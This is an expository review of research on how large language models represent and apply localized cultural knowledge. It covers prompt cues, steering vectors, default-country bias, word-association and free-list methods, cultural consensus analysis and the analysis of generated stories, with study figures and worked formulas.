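Most pumpkins in Japan are green. When Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green". They call this kind of difference the explicit–implicit localisation gap. For Turkish, it is

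gap = P(Turkish answer | English question with "I live in Turkey") − P(Turkish answer | same question in Turkish, no country named)

The researchers measured the gap between prompts that name a culture and prompts that don't, using two-option questions in seven models. One option was American and the other came from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The gap was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 for Aya 8B in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps, with 37 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 20 for the 70B version.

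The size of the gap depends heavily on the type of question. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer in each of the four question sets.

| Question set | Example | Country unnamed | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | In which city do I most likely live? | 42.6% | 100% |
| First names | Which name is most likely to be mine? | 60.7% | 90.9% |
| Questions written by OpenAI's o1-preview | What is the most common alcoholic drink around here? | 55.7% | 78.6% |
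| CulturalBench, an existing benchmark | Which style of festival expresses a collective identity? | 75.2% | 86.0% |

A model told that the user lives in Turkey needs hardly any cultural knowledge to prefer Istanbul to Chicago. Without that cue, it can only guess, and GPT-4o sensibly declined to answer 64% of the city questions. CulturalBench comes closest to testing knowledge of customs, and its gap between prompts with and without the cue was only 11 points.

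The formula also compares prompts that differ in two ways, because the one that names the country is in English and the other is in the local language. A model's poor Bengali could therefore produce a large gap by itself. But another experiment suggests that the cue itself matters. Veselovsky and colleagues put a single word in front of the local-language question, such as "baklava", "lira" or "Istanbul" for Turkey, and the gap shrank greatly for every model and language. "Baklava" doesn't reveal the answer to a question about cities, as "Istanbul" does. Mentioning an áo dài may work nearly as well as naming Vietnam, so the gap mainly affects requests in which only the language is local.

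### The effect on longer texts

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) turned descriptions of customs in 75 countries into 9,261 scenarios. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped birthday present, which by custom the host should put aside to open later. Models responded to the same scenarios in two formats, choosing between two actions or giving advice freely, with and without the country's name. Two model judges compared the free advice with the documented custom, and agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time.

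| Model | Correct choice: unnamed | Correct choice: named | Advice fits custom: unnamed | Advice fits custom: named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.9% | 75.6% | 43.7% | 58.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 83.7% | 40.4% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 75.9% | 87.3% | 51.9% | 74.5% |

Arif and colleagues conclude that models choose the documented behaviour far more often than they produce it. Guessing could account for most of this difference. If a model picks at random whenever it doesn't know a custom, Qwen's score of 87.3% on the choices means it knows 74.6% of the customs, which is almost the same as its score for free advice. The same correction gives 67.4% for Gemma, against 63.2% in free advice, and 51.2% for Llama, against 58.2%. It also doubles the apparent effect of naming the country on choices, to 11 or 12 points for Llama and Gemma and 23 for Qwen. After the correction, Gemma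 is the only model for which naming the country improves free advice much more than choices. The correction is rough, since a model that doesn't know a custom may follow a familiar one instead of guessing at random.

Naming a country can also make texts more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues gave five models 24 writing tasks, such as a story about a boy and his kite, in five languages. They collected 30 responses to each, with and without a sentence saying where the user lived, and used software to score how similar the responses were in meaning. Average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o, a difference that could be due to chance. Some increase is unavoidable, because stories written from a prompt that mentions Turkey will have Turkey in common.

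GPT-4o also compared pairs of texts and judged which relied more on stereotypes. For Gemma 2 9B, it picked texts written with the country named in 12.5% to 40.3% of comparisons, depending on the language, and texts written without it in about 1% or fewer. However, when GPT-4o judged which text was more faithful to the culture, it also favoured the texts with the country named, by 18.3% to 11.7% in Bengali and 26.7% to 8.3% in Turkish. One possible explanation for both results is that when the prompt names no country, a story about a boy and his kite may contain no recognisable culture, and therefore neither accurate cultural details nor clichés. No readers from these cultures checked GPT-4o's judgements.

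### Changing the culture inside the model

Veselovsky and colleagues also looked for the point inside Gemma 2 9B where a cue takes effect. Each of the model's layers updates the numbers that represent a token. Researchers can copy these numbers from one run of the model into another, a method called activation patching.

In one test, an English prompt asked for a common name "here" and offered (1) George and (2) Sergey. Without intervention, the model would choose George. The researchers ran the model on a Russian translation with the options labelled A and B, copied the numbers for its last token after a given layer, and pasted them into the English run. If the model then answered "B", the numbers had carried over a finished answer. If it answered "2", they had carried over something more general, which the model then applied to the English options.

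Pasting activations from early layers had little effect, and pasting them from late layers also carried over the letter. Pasting from about layers 23 to 30 made the model more likely to choose Sergey by his number in the English prompt. The same pattern was stronger when the copied activations came from a prompt that named the country. The language of a prompt and the name of a country therefore seem to work through the same part of the network, with language as the weaker signal.

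The next experiment used no cue in the prompt. The researchers calculated a steering vector, the average difference that a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" makes to the internal representation:

v = average representation with the sentence − average representation without it

They then added a multiple of v to the model's numbers at one layer while it answered. With vectors calculated from translated prompts, the share of local answers rose from 42.6% to 79.7% for cities and from 60.7% to 73.7% for names. On CulturalBench it rose only from 75.2% to 76.9%. Naming the country in words worked better on all four question sets. The researchers chose the layer and strength that performed best, so the gains from adding v may be somewhat overstated.

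Vectors calculated only from questions about first names worked about as well on the other three sets of questions as vectors calculated from all four. A vector calculated from first names presumably contains no information about what people drink, so the knowledge that rakı is Turkish must already be elsewhere in the network. The vector appears to make the model use that knowledge.

It is unclear how specific that setting is. With five options from five cultures, the average of the other cultures' vectors raised the share of Turkish answers from 28.5% to 44.1%. Veselovsky and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence of a general mechanism that matches answers to the language of the prompt. But if the model had been choosing the American option about a third of the time, avoiding that option could have the same effect.

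Steered texts were more varied than texts written with the country named in the prompt. GPT-4o also judged the steered texts less stereotyped in every language except French, and more faithful in every language except Turkish. But with the vector for Turkey, the model answered an English request for a traditional dance with the dabke, which the text attributed to Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. With the vector for Bangladesh, it described Bharatanatyam, a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in southern India. The vectors seem to have moved the model to roughly the right region, but not always to the right country.

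Arif and colleagues give stronger evidence that a model can have knowledge it doesn't use. In a sample of 400 scenarios, 58.8% of Llama's advice and 68.0% of Gemma's fitted the real custom. When the researchers added a false custom to the prompt, for example that Indonesians open gifts immediately, the figures fell to 18.0% and 14.2%. When they stopped the rest of the computation from drawing on the false sentence, the figures rose to 58.0% and 66.5%, so the sentence had left the models' knowledge almost intact. A cue can override a model's knowledge as well as bring it out. A story prompt with a mistaken premise may therefore produce a mistaken story from a well-informed model.

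### Which country a model assumes

When Arif and colleagues left the country out of the prompt, free-form advice fitted the customs of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States more often than those of other countries, by 22 to 26 points. Naming the country reduced the difference to between 7 and 9 points. Adding "United States" also changed the model's internal representations less than adding any other country, as if it were already the default. Advice that suits Australia isn't an error when the prompt names no country, but it shows which customs the model follows by default.

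Mor-Lan and colleagues asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number, in 12 languages. In languages other than English, 50% of responses included the correct answer for the United States. If the responses had reflected only the countries where people speak each language, 26% would have included it, because some of those countries share American answers. Models more often added an unnecessary American answer to the correct local one (17.5% of responses) than replaced the local answer (6.5%). On leisure and culture questions, American answers exceeded the expected share by only 7 points, but the bias between countries that share a language was stronger. Across all topics in Spanish, models favoured Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras and Bolivia.

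The default looks different when a model has to pick a country. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions on 66 cultural topics and translated them into 24 languages. In a typical prompt, they asked what values shape family life "in region/place" and told the model to be brief and choose the place itself. Eight models, none of them current, answered the questions, and GPT-4o mini identified the countries in their answers. In a manual check of 264 items, GPT-4o mini was right 98% of the time.

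Models chose a country where the language of the prompt is official in 66% of answers, ranging from 43% for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. The share was 83% in Assamese but only 31% in English, although English is official in many countries. Japan was the most mentioned foreign country, with about 13,300 mentions in roughly 253,000 answers, compared with 9,500 for the United States and 3,900 for India. Five models mentioned Japan more often than the United States, two mentioned it less often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned them equally often.

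Japan appears in about one answer in twenty, so "obsessed" is a strong word, but Japan comes up much more often in some languages. English prompts produced 2,893 mentions of Japan in 10,560 answers, more than the 2,028 for the United States, while Hausa prompts produced 30. Models mentioned Japan less often in answers about politics and history than in answers about most other topics.

These results are compatible with the evidence for an American default, because the instruction to choose a place changes the task. A model asked for an example of how values shape family life may pick Japan because it seems distinctive, as a teacher might, so the answer shows which cultures the model tends to use as examples. When a user asks for an emergency number, the model has to assume where the user is, and its answer shows which country it treats as the default. A story prompt could bring out either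 tendency.

To find out when the preference for Japan appears, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight models before and after post-training, using only English prompts. The average number of mentions per 1,320 questions rose from 148 to 341 for Japan and from 299 to 343 for the United States. But before post-training, the models gave no usable answer to an average of 243 questions, compared with 13 afterwards. As a share of the questions they did answer, mentions of Japan rose from about 14% to 26%, while mentions of the United States fell from 28% to 26%.

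The developers of the OLMo models release versions from intermediate stages of training, so changes can be traced to a particular stage. The largest change came with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is trained on example dialogues. At this stage, mentions of Japan rose from 35 to 395 in OLMo 3 7B. In OLMo 2 7B they rose only from 64 to 130, while mentions of the United States rose from 97 to 520. The same stage of training can therefore favour different countries, presumably because the examples differ, though the study did not examine them. Mor-Lan and colleagues also found that post-training increased American answers, and that the increase closely followed the number of alternatives a model listed. A model that learns to list several possibilities may routinely include the United States.

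### Command of a language and access to knowledge

A model that answers questions about Greece badly in Greek may know little about Greece, or it may be poor at Greek. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations with about 80 models and 13 languages. The models answered questions about local culture and questions that required no local knowledge, both in English and in the local language. The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares two gaps to remove an influence that both share. An invented example for Vietnamese shows the calculation.

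| Type of question | English | Vietnamese | Vietnamese minus English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No local knowledge needed | 80% | 60% | −20 points |
| About Vietnam | 65% | 60% | −5 points |
| Difference between the gaps | | | +15 points |

The model scores 20 points lower in Vietnamese than in English on general questions, but only 5 points lower on questions about Vietnam. The 15-point difference suggests that asking in Vietnamese helps the model recall local knowledge, but that its weaker Vietnamese outweighs this benefit.

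Percentages are awkward to compare when one set of questions is harder than the other, so Zhang and colleagues used a model from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − θ))

Here b is the difficulty of a question and θ is the model's ability on that type of question in that language. They then compared abilities instead of percentages. On this scale, the three differences in the table would be about −0.98, −0.21 and +0.77.

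In the real data, ability on general questions was lower in the local language for every model and language shown in the main results, by 0.79 on average. Ability on cultural questions was higher in the local language for Chinese and French, but not for most of the other languages. After subtracting the general gap, the local language had an advantage on cultural questions in 98% of cases. Four proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, usually did better on cultural questions in the local language even without this correction.

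The way the researchers built the two sets of questions weakens the conclusion. The general questions come from a benchmark originally written in English, while the cultural ones come mostly from local exams and benchmarks, and a model translated them into English. Each set may therefore be easier in its original language, either because translation makes questions less clear or because the models' training data included the originals. Either effect would make models appear to do better in the local language even if they could access the same knowledge in both languages. Native speakers removed poor translations, which only partly solves the problem.

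Every cultural question was multiple-choice and began by naming the country. The experiment therefore tests whether a language helps once the question has named the country, not whether the language alone would lead a model to draw on that country when writing a story.

### Varying the cue as well as the question

A test that uses only one kind of cue can't separate missing knowledge from a different default. A better design repeats both the question and the writing task with several cues. The test of measurement units by Miao and colleagues offers a model for this. It presents each conversation at six levels, from a bare question to one in which the user says "I am from" a particular country. One level is a conversation without any hints, which helps to separate the effect of a hint from that of a longer prompt. A similar test for weddings might look like this:

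| Cue | Closed question | Story prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | What colour does a bride wear? | Write a short story about a family wedding. |
| Language only | The same question in Vietnamese | The same prompt in Vietnamese |
| One local detail | My sister is getting married after Tết. What colour will she wear? | Write a short story about a family wedding just after Tết. |
| Country named | What colour does a bride wear in Vietnam? | Write a short story about a family wedding in Vietnam. |

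If the red áo dài appears in both columns only when the prompt names Vietnam, the model has learned the custom but doesn't apply it by default. If it appears in the answers at every level but never in the stories, a missing cue can't explain its absence from the stories. The Vietnamese prompts also need a comparison task without local content, because clumsy Vietnamese could weaken a story about any wedding.

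Naming a country in a story prompt may lead the model to exaggerate the country's culture, just as persona prompts on questionnaires may exaggerate an identity. A user who asks for a wedding "in Vietnam" has made the country part of the assignment, so a lotus pond and a red tunic may be the model's attempt to do what the user asked. Veselovsky and colleagues' results suggest that this happens to dominant cultures too. Gemma 2 9B's highest stereotype score, 40.3%, came from English prompts in which the user lived in the United States. When no country was named, the score was 0.8%. Before concluding that a model stereotypes Vietnam in particular, a researcher should therefore also ask for weddings "in the United States" and read some stories written in Vietnamese from a prompt that names no country.

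## Word associations, free lists and cultural consensus analysis

Anyone who writes a multiple-choice question about the colour of a wedding tunic has already decided that the colour matters and which answers are possible. Psychologists and anthropologists have methods that let respondents decide more of this. The answers are single words or short lists, so researchers can still count them and compare populations.

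### The first words that come to mind

In a word association test, the researcher shows people a cue word and asks for the first words that come to mind. The Small World of Words project runs this test online in 20 languages, asking volunteers for up to three responses to each cue. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues, 2026) describes the German version. Someone who sees "Kälte" (cold) might type "Nässe" (wetness) and "Winter". The researchers counted how often each response followed each cue and put the counts in a table of 5,877 cues by 85,227 responses.

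Comparing such tables can show differences between populations that share a language. For the cue "red", British participants tended to think of "see red" (become angry), while Australians tended to think of "red tape". But volunteers do not represent a whole country. About 65% of the German participants who reported their education had a higher-education degree, compared with 33% of adults in Germany.

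In *From Word to World*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used the English and Chinese data to test Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They chose 881 cues that both datasets contain and compared the models with two groups of people, one from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, and the other from China. They gave each model an unfinished sentence saying that people often associate the cue with the following words, then calculated how probable each candidate word was as a continuation, instead of collecting words that the model generated.

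Their measure checks how many of a group's associations appear among the model's K most probable words, and gives more weight to the common ones:

PWR@K = Σ_i (1/i) · [word i is in the model's top K] / Σ_i (1/i)

Here i is a word's rank in the group's list, with the most frequent word ranked first. Suppose the group's associations with "wedding" are, in order, "dress", "ring", "cake" and "white". A model with only "dress" and "cake" in its top K scores (1 + 1/3) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 0.64. A model with "ring", "cake" and "white" but not "dress" scores only 0.52.

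The table shows percentage scores at K = 20 under three conditions: with no culture named, with the culture named in the prompt, and after training with CultureSteer, the researchers' own method.

| Group | Llama: unnamed | Llama: named | Llama: trained | Qwen: unnamed | Qwen: named | Qwen: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42.5 | 61.0 | 80.1 | 35.9 | 50.7 | 72.1 |
| United Kingdom | 35.9 | 49.3 | 61.9 | 30.0 | 39.9 | 57.5 |
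| Australia and New Zealand | 33.7 | 45.9 | 58.8 | 28.4 | 37.6 | 52.2 |
| China | 24.0 | 29.8 | 33.5 | 24.1 | 42.8 | 58.8 |

Dai and colleagues conclude that both models lean towards American culture, but sample size may explain part of the gap between the English-speaking groups. In total, 3,895 Americans and 645 British people responded to the 52 cues about the physical world. If nobody saw more than one of these cues, that is about 75 Americans and 12 British people per cue. When only a dozen people respond to a cue, most of the words will have come from one person each, and no model can predict those well. China had about 38 participants per cue, so its low scores need another explanation as well. Dai and colleagues attribute them to culture rather than the language of the prompt. But for Llama, a weak command of Chinese may also matter, since naming China raised its score by only 6 points,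 compared with 19 for Qwen.

CultureSteer trains a model further on people's real associations. For each culture c it also learns a matrix W_c, which shifts the model's internal representation h:

h_c = h + ε · h · W_c

where ε is a small number that controls the strength of the shift. The gains are large, but most of them do not come from the part that is specific to a culture. When the researchers left out the matrix, Llama still scored 76.1 for the United States, so the general training accounts for about 34 of the 38 points gained. That training may have taught the model how to do association tests as much as anything about America. The matrix made a bigger difference for Qwen and China, where it raised the score from 44.3 to 58.8.

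The trained models also scored about 4 to 6 points higher on BLEnD, the test of everyday knowledge, and did better in seven of eight comparisons on the World Values Survey. Both tests are closed probes, and nobody checked whether a model with more Chinese word associations writes a different story about a Chinese family.

### One typical person, repeated a hundred times

Ranking words by probability doesn't show how varied a model's answers would be. In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) asked three models for associations with 490 English cues, 100 times per cue, and compared the answers with those of 100 people. They counted the different first answers to each cue and measured how typical the answers were. An answer's typicality is how many standard deviations its popularity among people is above the average for all the answers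 people gave to that cue.

| Respondent | Different answers per cue, T = 1 | Different answers per cue, T = 2 | Typicality, T = 1 | Typicality, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 14.5 | 33.8 | 1.50 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 27.5 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.56 | 2.47 |

The people gave 38.4 different answers per cue, with a typicality of 1.67. For the cue "beach", 47% of them answered "sand", while Qwen produced it every time. Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to a single prototypical person who always gives the most common answer. A higher temperature made the two smaller models' answers almost as varied as people's, but only by adding answers that people rarely or never gave.

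This matters for tests of culture because a model can score well by giving a population's most common answer while missing people's other associations. However, the three models are fairly small, and the study didn't compare cultures. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, from 2026, reports a similar loss of variety in associations with ambiguous images. It also distinguishes a respondent's own associations from predictions of what a group would say. Dai and colleagues asked what "people" associate with a word, which is closer to asking for a prediction.

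### Free lists and Smith's index

Free listing asks people to name all the members of a domain they can think of, such as the animals of a region or everything that belongs to a wedding. Anthropologists assume that the most important items are those that many people name and that they name early. Smith's salience index combines both. If a person's list has L items, the item in place k scores

s = (L − k + 1) / L

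and an item missing from the list scores 0. The index is the average over all respondents. Suppose one person in Vietnam lists five things that belong to a wedding and puts betel and areca second, which scores (5 − 2 + 1) / 5 = 0.8. Another person doesn't mention them, which scores 0. The index for betel and areca is then 0.4.

Not everyone calculates salience the same way. *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* prints the formula without the "+ 1", which would give the first person's betel and areca a score of 0.6. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati*, a study of 399 people's lists of foods, rescales each person's scores to add up to 1, which would make that score 0.27. The researchers then plot the foods in order of salience and draw a line where the curve flattens, because the items beyond that point came from only a few people or from the ends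 of lists.

An index like this could show which customs belong in a test. If hardly anyone in Vietnam mentioned the colour of the tunic but nearly everyone began with betel and areca, a quiz that gives the two equal weight would measure the wrong thing. The lists still need interpretation. In *Parental perspectives on children's social learning in four cultures*, researchers had to sort parents' answers about what children learn into 27 categories before they could count them. People may also leave out things that seem too obvious to mention, such as the bride at a wedding.

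How much free lists vary between languages also depends on the domain. *Conceptualisations of landscape differ across European languages* compared the five most salient items in each of seven languages and found 14 different terms in the landscape lists but only eight in the animal lists. A model could therefore look culturally neutral when it lists animals but not when it describes a village.

No study appears to have applied Smith's index to lists written by language models. One difficulty is that a model's list has no natural stopping point. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), which uses lists of animals to study memory search, gave people three minutes but set the length of each model's list by drawing from the lengths of human lists. Smith's index depends on list length. An item in second place scores 0.8 in a list of five and 0.9 in a list of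 ten, so a researcher who asked a model for ten items would partly determine the scores by choosing that number.

The closest research counts the names that models list but does not score their order. In *One world, one opinion?*, Goethals and Rhue (2025) asked three models in ten languages who the greatest, most famous or most important members of 15 professions were. They ran 11,250 prompts, and the average reply contained 5.8 names. Isaac Newton was the most frequently named mathematician in every language. Answers about political figures varied more. The most frequently named was Gandhi in most languages, Mao Zedong in Russian and Chinese, and Nelson Mandela in Urdu and Bengali. Some of this agreement may reflect worldwide fame, since the study did not compare the models' answers with lists by speakers of the ten languages.

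### The first item on the list

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) includes human answers for comparison. Parikh asked 105 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1, to name one member of each of 96 categories, such as trees or tools, usually eight times per category. For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with the first item on each list written by American students, who had been asked around 2004 to name as many members as they could.

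On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Oak accounted for 95% of the trees the models named but 31% of the students' first answers. Some common human answers were rare among the models. When asked for a fruit, 14% of students named an orange first, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were oranges. The students were starting a list while the models were giving a single answer, but this difference seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

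Countries were the main exception. Sixty-six percent of the students named the United States, where they lived. The models, which have no home country, named it twice in 820 answers and spread the rest over countries such as Japan, France and Canada. The choice of Japan fits the earlier finding that models often pick it when a prompt tells them to choose a place themselves.

Parikh also removed the one-word limit to test whether it had caused the uniformity. Oak was still the first tree named in 95% of replies, even though the models could now answer in full sentences. The limit did affect the answers about painters. Picasso was the most common one-word answer, while Vincent van Gogh was the most common in longer replies, perhaps because his name doesn't fit into one word. So a model's preferred answer often carries over to a longer reply to the same question, but this test doesn't show whether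 it carries over to a story in which a child happens to climb a tree.

Post-training seems to strengthen these preferences more than it creates them. In OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning on example dialogues raised the share of answers that matched the most common answer among the panel's 105 models from 23% to 54%. But before this fine-tuning, when Parikh compared the probabilities the model gave to the panel's most common answers, the most common one was already the most probable in 68% of the categories.

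### Finding the answers without an answer key

A teacher who lost the answer key to a test could still work out most of it from the students' papers. Good students agree with one another because they know the answers, while weak students agree mostly by luck. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) turned this idea into a mathematical theory for anthropologists who don't know a culture's right answers or which informants know them.

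In its basic form, the theory assumes that every question has one answer that the culture shares, and that people answer independently. An informant i knows the answer with probability D_i, called competence, and otherwise guesses among L options. (L here is the number of options, not the length of a list.) Two informants give the same answer when both know it, with probability D_i · D_j. If at least one of them guesses, they match with probability 1/L. Together this gives

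P(match) = D_i · D_j + (1 − D_i · D_j) / L

With competences of 0.8 and 0.6 and four options, the product of the competences is 0.48, so the expected agreement is 0.48 + 0.52/4 = 0.61.

The researcher works in the opposite direction. From 61% agreement one can recover the product, (4 × 0.61 − 1) / 3 = 0.48, but not the two competences. A third informant makes this possible. Suppose this person agrees with the first 55% of the time and with the second 47.5%, which gives products of 0.40 and 0.30. Then

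D_1² = (0.48 × 0.40) / 0.30 = 0.64

so the first informant's competence is 0.8, and the other two have competences of 0.6 and 0.5. The researcher then gives the more competent informants more weight when estimating the answers. If the first informant says the tunic is red and the second says it is white, the odds are about 2.4 to 1 in favour of red. In domains that people know well, *Culture as Consensus* reports good results with as few as four informants.

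Before trusting the answer key, researchers check whether a single pattern explains most of the agreement among respondents. If it doesn't, the sample may contain two groups with different answers, such as Kinh and Cham families, whose weddings differ. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) builds on a later version of the theory that allows several answer keys. An ordinary benchmark has no such check, because its author sets one answer for everybody.

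### People and models in one analysis

In August 2026, Pothugunta and Lalor applied the method to language models in *Carefully Considering Culture*. They used World Values Survey questions on 12 subjects, with human answers from ten countries. Five represented ethnically more uniform countries (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five represented more diverse ones (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States). Ten models answered under six prompts, giving 60 sets of answers for each country. Because the answers are ratings, the researchers measured agreement by correlation instead of the matching formula.

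First, they analysed people and models together and estimated each one's competence. People had the highest average competence on happiness, political participation, migration, trust and social values. Some models did better on other subjects. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, came closest to the shared answers on corruption and religion.

Pothugunta and Lalor warn against reading this as better cultural knowledge. Someone who disagrees with most Greeks about religion may still know what most Greeks think, whereas someone who names the wrong dish for a feast lacks knowledge. On a value survey, "competence" therefore means giving typical answers. A model's answers can easily be more typical than the average person's, as Qwen's were in the association test.

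The researchers then analysed people and models separately and compared the two sets of shared answers. They also compared how much of each group's agreement a single pattern explained. In the table, a positive difference means the models agreed with one another more than people did.

| Subject | Same shared answer, uniform countries | Same shared answer, diverse countries | Difference in agreement, uniform | Difference in agreement, diverse |
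|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 80% | 100% | +0.18 | +0.17 |
| Corruption | 88% | 80% | +0.12 | +0.23 |
| Science and technology | 48% | 36% | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | 44% | −0.31 | −0.03 |

On religion and corruption, the models mostly reproduced people's shared answers but overstated how much people agree. On science and technology, the models agreed with one another, but their shared answers often did not match people's. Overall, the difference was positive in 18 of the 24 combinations of subject and type of country.

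Part of this agreement comes from the choice of models. Five of the ten belong to the Qwen family, and each model appears six times with different prompts. The 60 sets of answers are therefore far from independent, although independence is one of the theory's basic requirements. This matters less when people and models are analysed together, because the people in a national sample greatly outnumber the 60 sets and largely determine the shared answers.

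Consensus analysis removes one weakness of cultural tests, the answer key that an outsider imposes. But Pothugunta and Lalor applied it to survey answers rather than free text, so their results don't show which customs a model would mention unprompted. The original theory also covers fill-in-the-blank answers, and researchers could base the questions on free lists. They would learn what people consider important and what they agree on before looking for those customs, and the words for them, in long texts.

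### Whether a model can be an informant

Researchers who ask a model a hundred times and compare the results with a hundred people are treating its answers as if they came from a population, but they are a hundred draws from one probability distribution. This matters because consensus analysis uses agreement as evidence of knowledge, which is valid only if people who don't know the answer make different mistakes. If, on each four-option question, a model gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten, two of its answers to a question will match about 81% of the time, and the estimated competence of each run will be about 0.86. The analysis would then produce, with high confidence, an answer key in which every answer is wrong.

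Asking many different models adds less variety than one might hope. Parikh found that models that avoid the most common answer mostly choose the same second one. Mustard, for example, made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, cite mixed evidence on persona prompts, another possible source of variety. Argyle and colleagues argue that models given realistic backstories can reproduce human results on some tasks, while Wang and colleagues found that such answers misrepresent groups and erase the differences within them.

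Kapania and colleagues used GPT-4 as an informant. They asked 19 qualitative researchers in the United States to each repeat an interview from one of their own studies, with the model playing the participant. These researchers wrote the personas, questioned the model for 30 to 45 minutes, and compared its replies with a transcript of the human interview.

At first, many researchers were surprised by how plausible the answers were. One recognised older people's complaints about having no say over daily routines in care homes. Differences emerged as the conversations went on. The model gave plenty of detail but mentioned few particular people, places or incidents. A researcher who studied workers managed by software noticed that the model, answering as a worker, also listed benefits that managers believe in but workers rarely experience. Another researcher's questions assumed that ride-hailing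 apps tell drivers too little. Some real drivers had disputed this, but the model accepted it.

A researcher first described the participant as a low-income Latina from Southeast Texas who had been admitted to an elite university, and then simply as an applicant admitted to such a university. The researcher thought the first persona's answers described her community by what it lacked and overlooked its strengths. The second persona had resources, family support and an early start. Other personas attributed their opinions to their identity, with phrases such as "Being non-binary and Black", which real participants don't always do.

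These are the judgements of 19 people about one model that is now old. They knew which interview came from the model, and they had a professional interest in the answer, since several feared that simulated interviews would devalue their work. A newer model might well contradict an interviewer or tell a more specific story. Other objections would remain however good the text became. The people whose posts ended up in the training data never agreed to be interviewed, and a model can't provide information about a community if nobody has written it down. Some of the researchers thought simulated interviews could be useful for testing questions or training students, but others disagreed.

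Researchers can still use the same methods to study the model itself. A hundred wedding lists from a model are good evidence of what it lists when asked about weddings, even though they are poor evidence about families in Vietnam. Comparing them with lists from Vietnamese families would show which customs the model puts first and which it leaves out.

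## Measuring cultural vocabulary across many generated texts

Asking a model to list customs shows which ones it names on request. To find out which customs appear in its stories, researchers have to search the stories, and a program can search far more than anyone could read. In the basic experiment, researchers keep the task fixed, change only the nationality or language in the prompt, and collect several texts for each version.

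Later work of this kind builds on Bhatt and Diaz. A typical prompt was "Write a children's story about honesty for a Japanese kid in English". They took 35 story topics from children's story websites, and used American and Indian school textbooks and online encyclopaedias to help draw up 345 topics to explain, from elections to inertia. Using six models and 193 nationalities, they generated over 370,000 stories and 3.6 million explanations. The explanations were limited to 100 tokens, so many probably stop after a few sentences.

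### Differences between countries and between samples

To compare two texts, Bhatt and Diaz counted how many words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and divided by the length of the longer text. "Anna wore a white dress to church" and "Lan wore a red dress to church" differ in two words out of seven, a distance of 0.29. They then combined the distances d between all pairs of n texts into a variance:

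variance = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j ½ · d(i, j)²

They calculated the variance across nationalities and among repeated texts written for the same nationality. For every model and both tasks, the variance was higher across nationalities. It was also higher for stories than for explanations. Explanations varied a lot on some topics and little on others, presumably because a topic like elections differs between countries, while a topic like inertia is the same everywhere.

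The formula may exaggerate the difference because its double sum includes each text's distance from itself, which is always 0. These zeros make up 5 of the 25 terms when there are five texts, but only one term in 193 when there are 193 texts. If Bhatt and Diaz applied the same formula to the five texts for one nationality, the variance within nationalities would come out about 20% lower than the variance across them even if nationality had no effect. A later experiment, described below, averaged over pairs of stories and still found that stories for the same country were more alike, so the basic result seems to hold.

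It is also hard to tell from the distance what kind of difference nationality makes. "Lan married the man her parents chose" and "Lan fled the man her parents chose" differ in one word out of seven. By this measure they are closer than the two sentences about Anna and Lan, which describe the same event with a different name and colour.

### Similar values and similar words

Bhatt and Diaz then asked whether countries with similar values get similar texts. They took one country at a time and ranked all the others twice, by how similar their texts were to that country's and by how close their people's survey answers were. Kendall's rank correlation compares the two rankings. If there are no ties, it is

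τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

so if the rankings agree on 55% of pairs and disagree on 45%, τ is 0.10. The correlations were close to 0. They were mostly slightly positive with Hofstede's six dimensions, which covered 94 countries, and mostly slightly negative with 249 questions from the World Values Survey, which covered 64. All were statistically significant, but with so many texts even a tiny correlation would be. There was no simple divide between Western and other countries either. In GPT-3.5's stories, for example, the correlation was positive for Russia, China and Australia and negative for the United States and Canada.

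Bhatt and Diaz compared models' texts with people's survey answers, but they never gave the models a survey. Their data therefore don't quite support their conclusion that tests of cultural knowledge and values do not correlate with performance in realistic tasks. A model whose survey answers closely match people's might write different stories from one whose answers don't, and this experiment would not reveal it. Testing that would require survey answers and stories from the same models.

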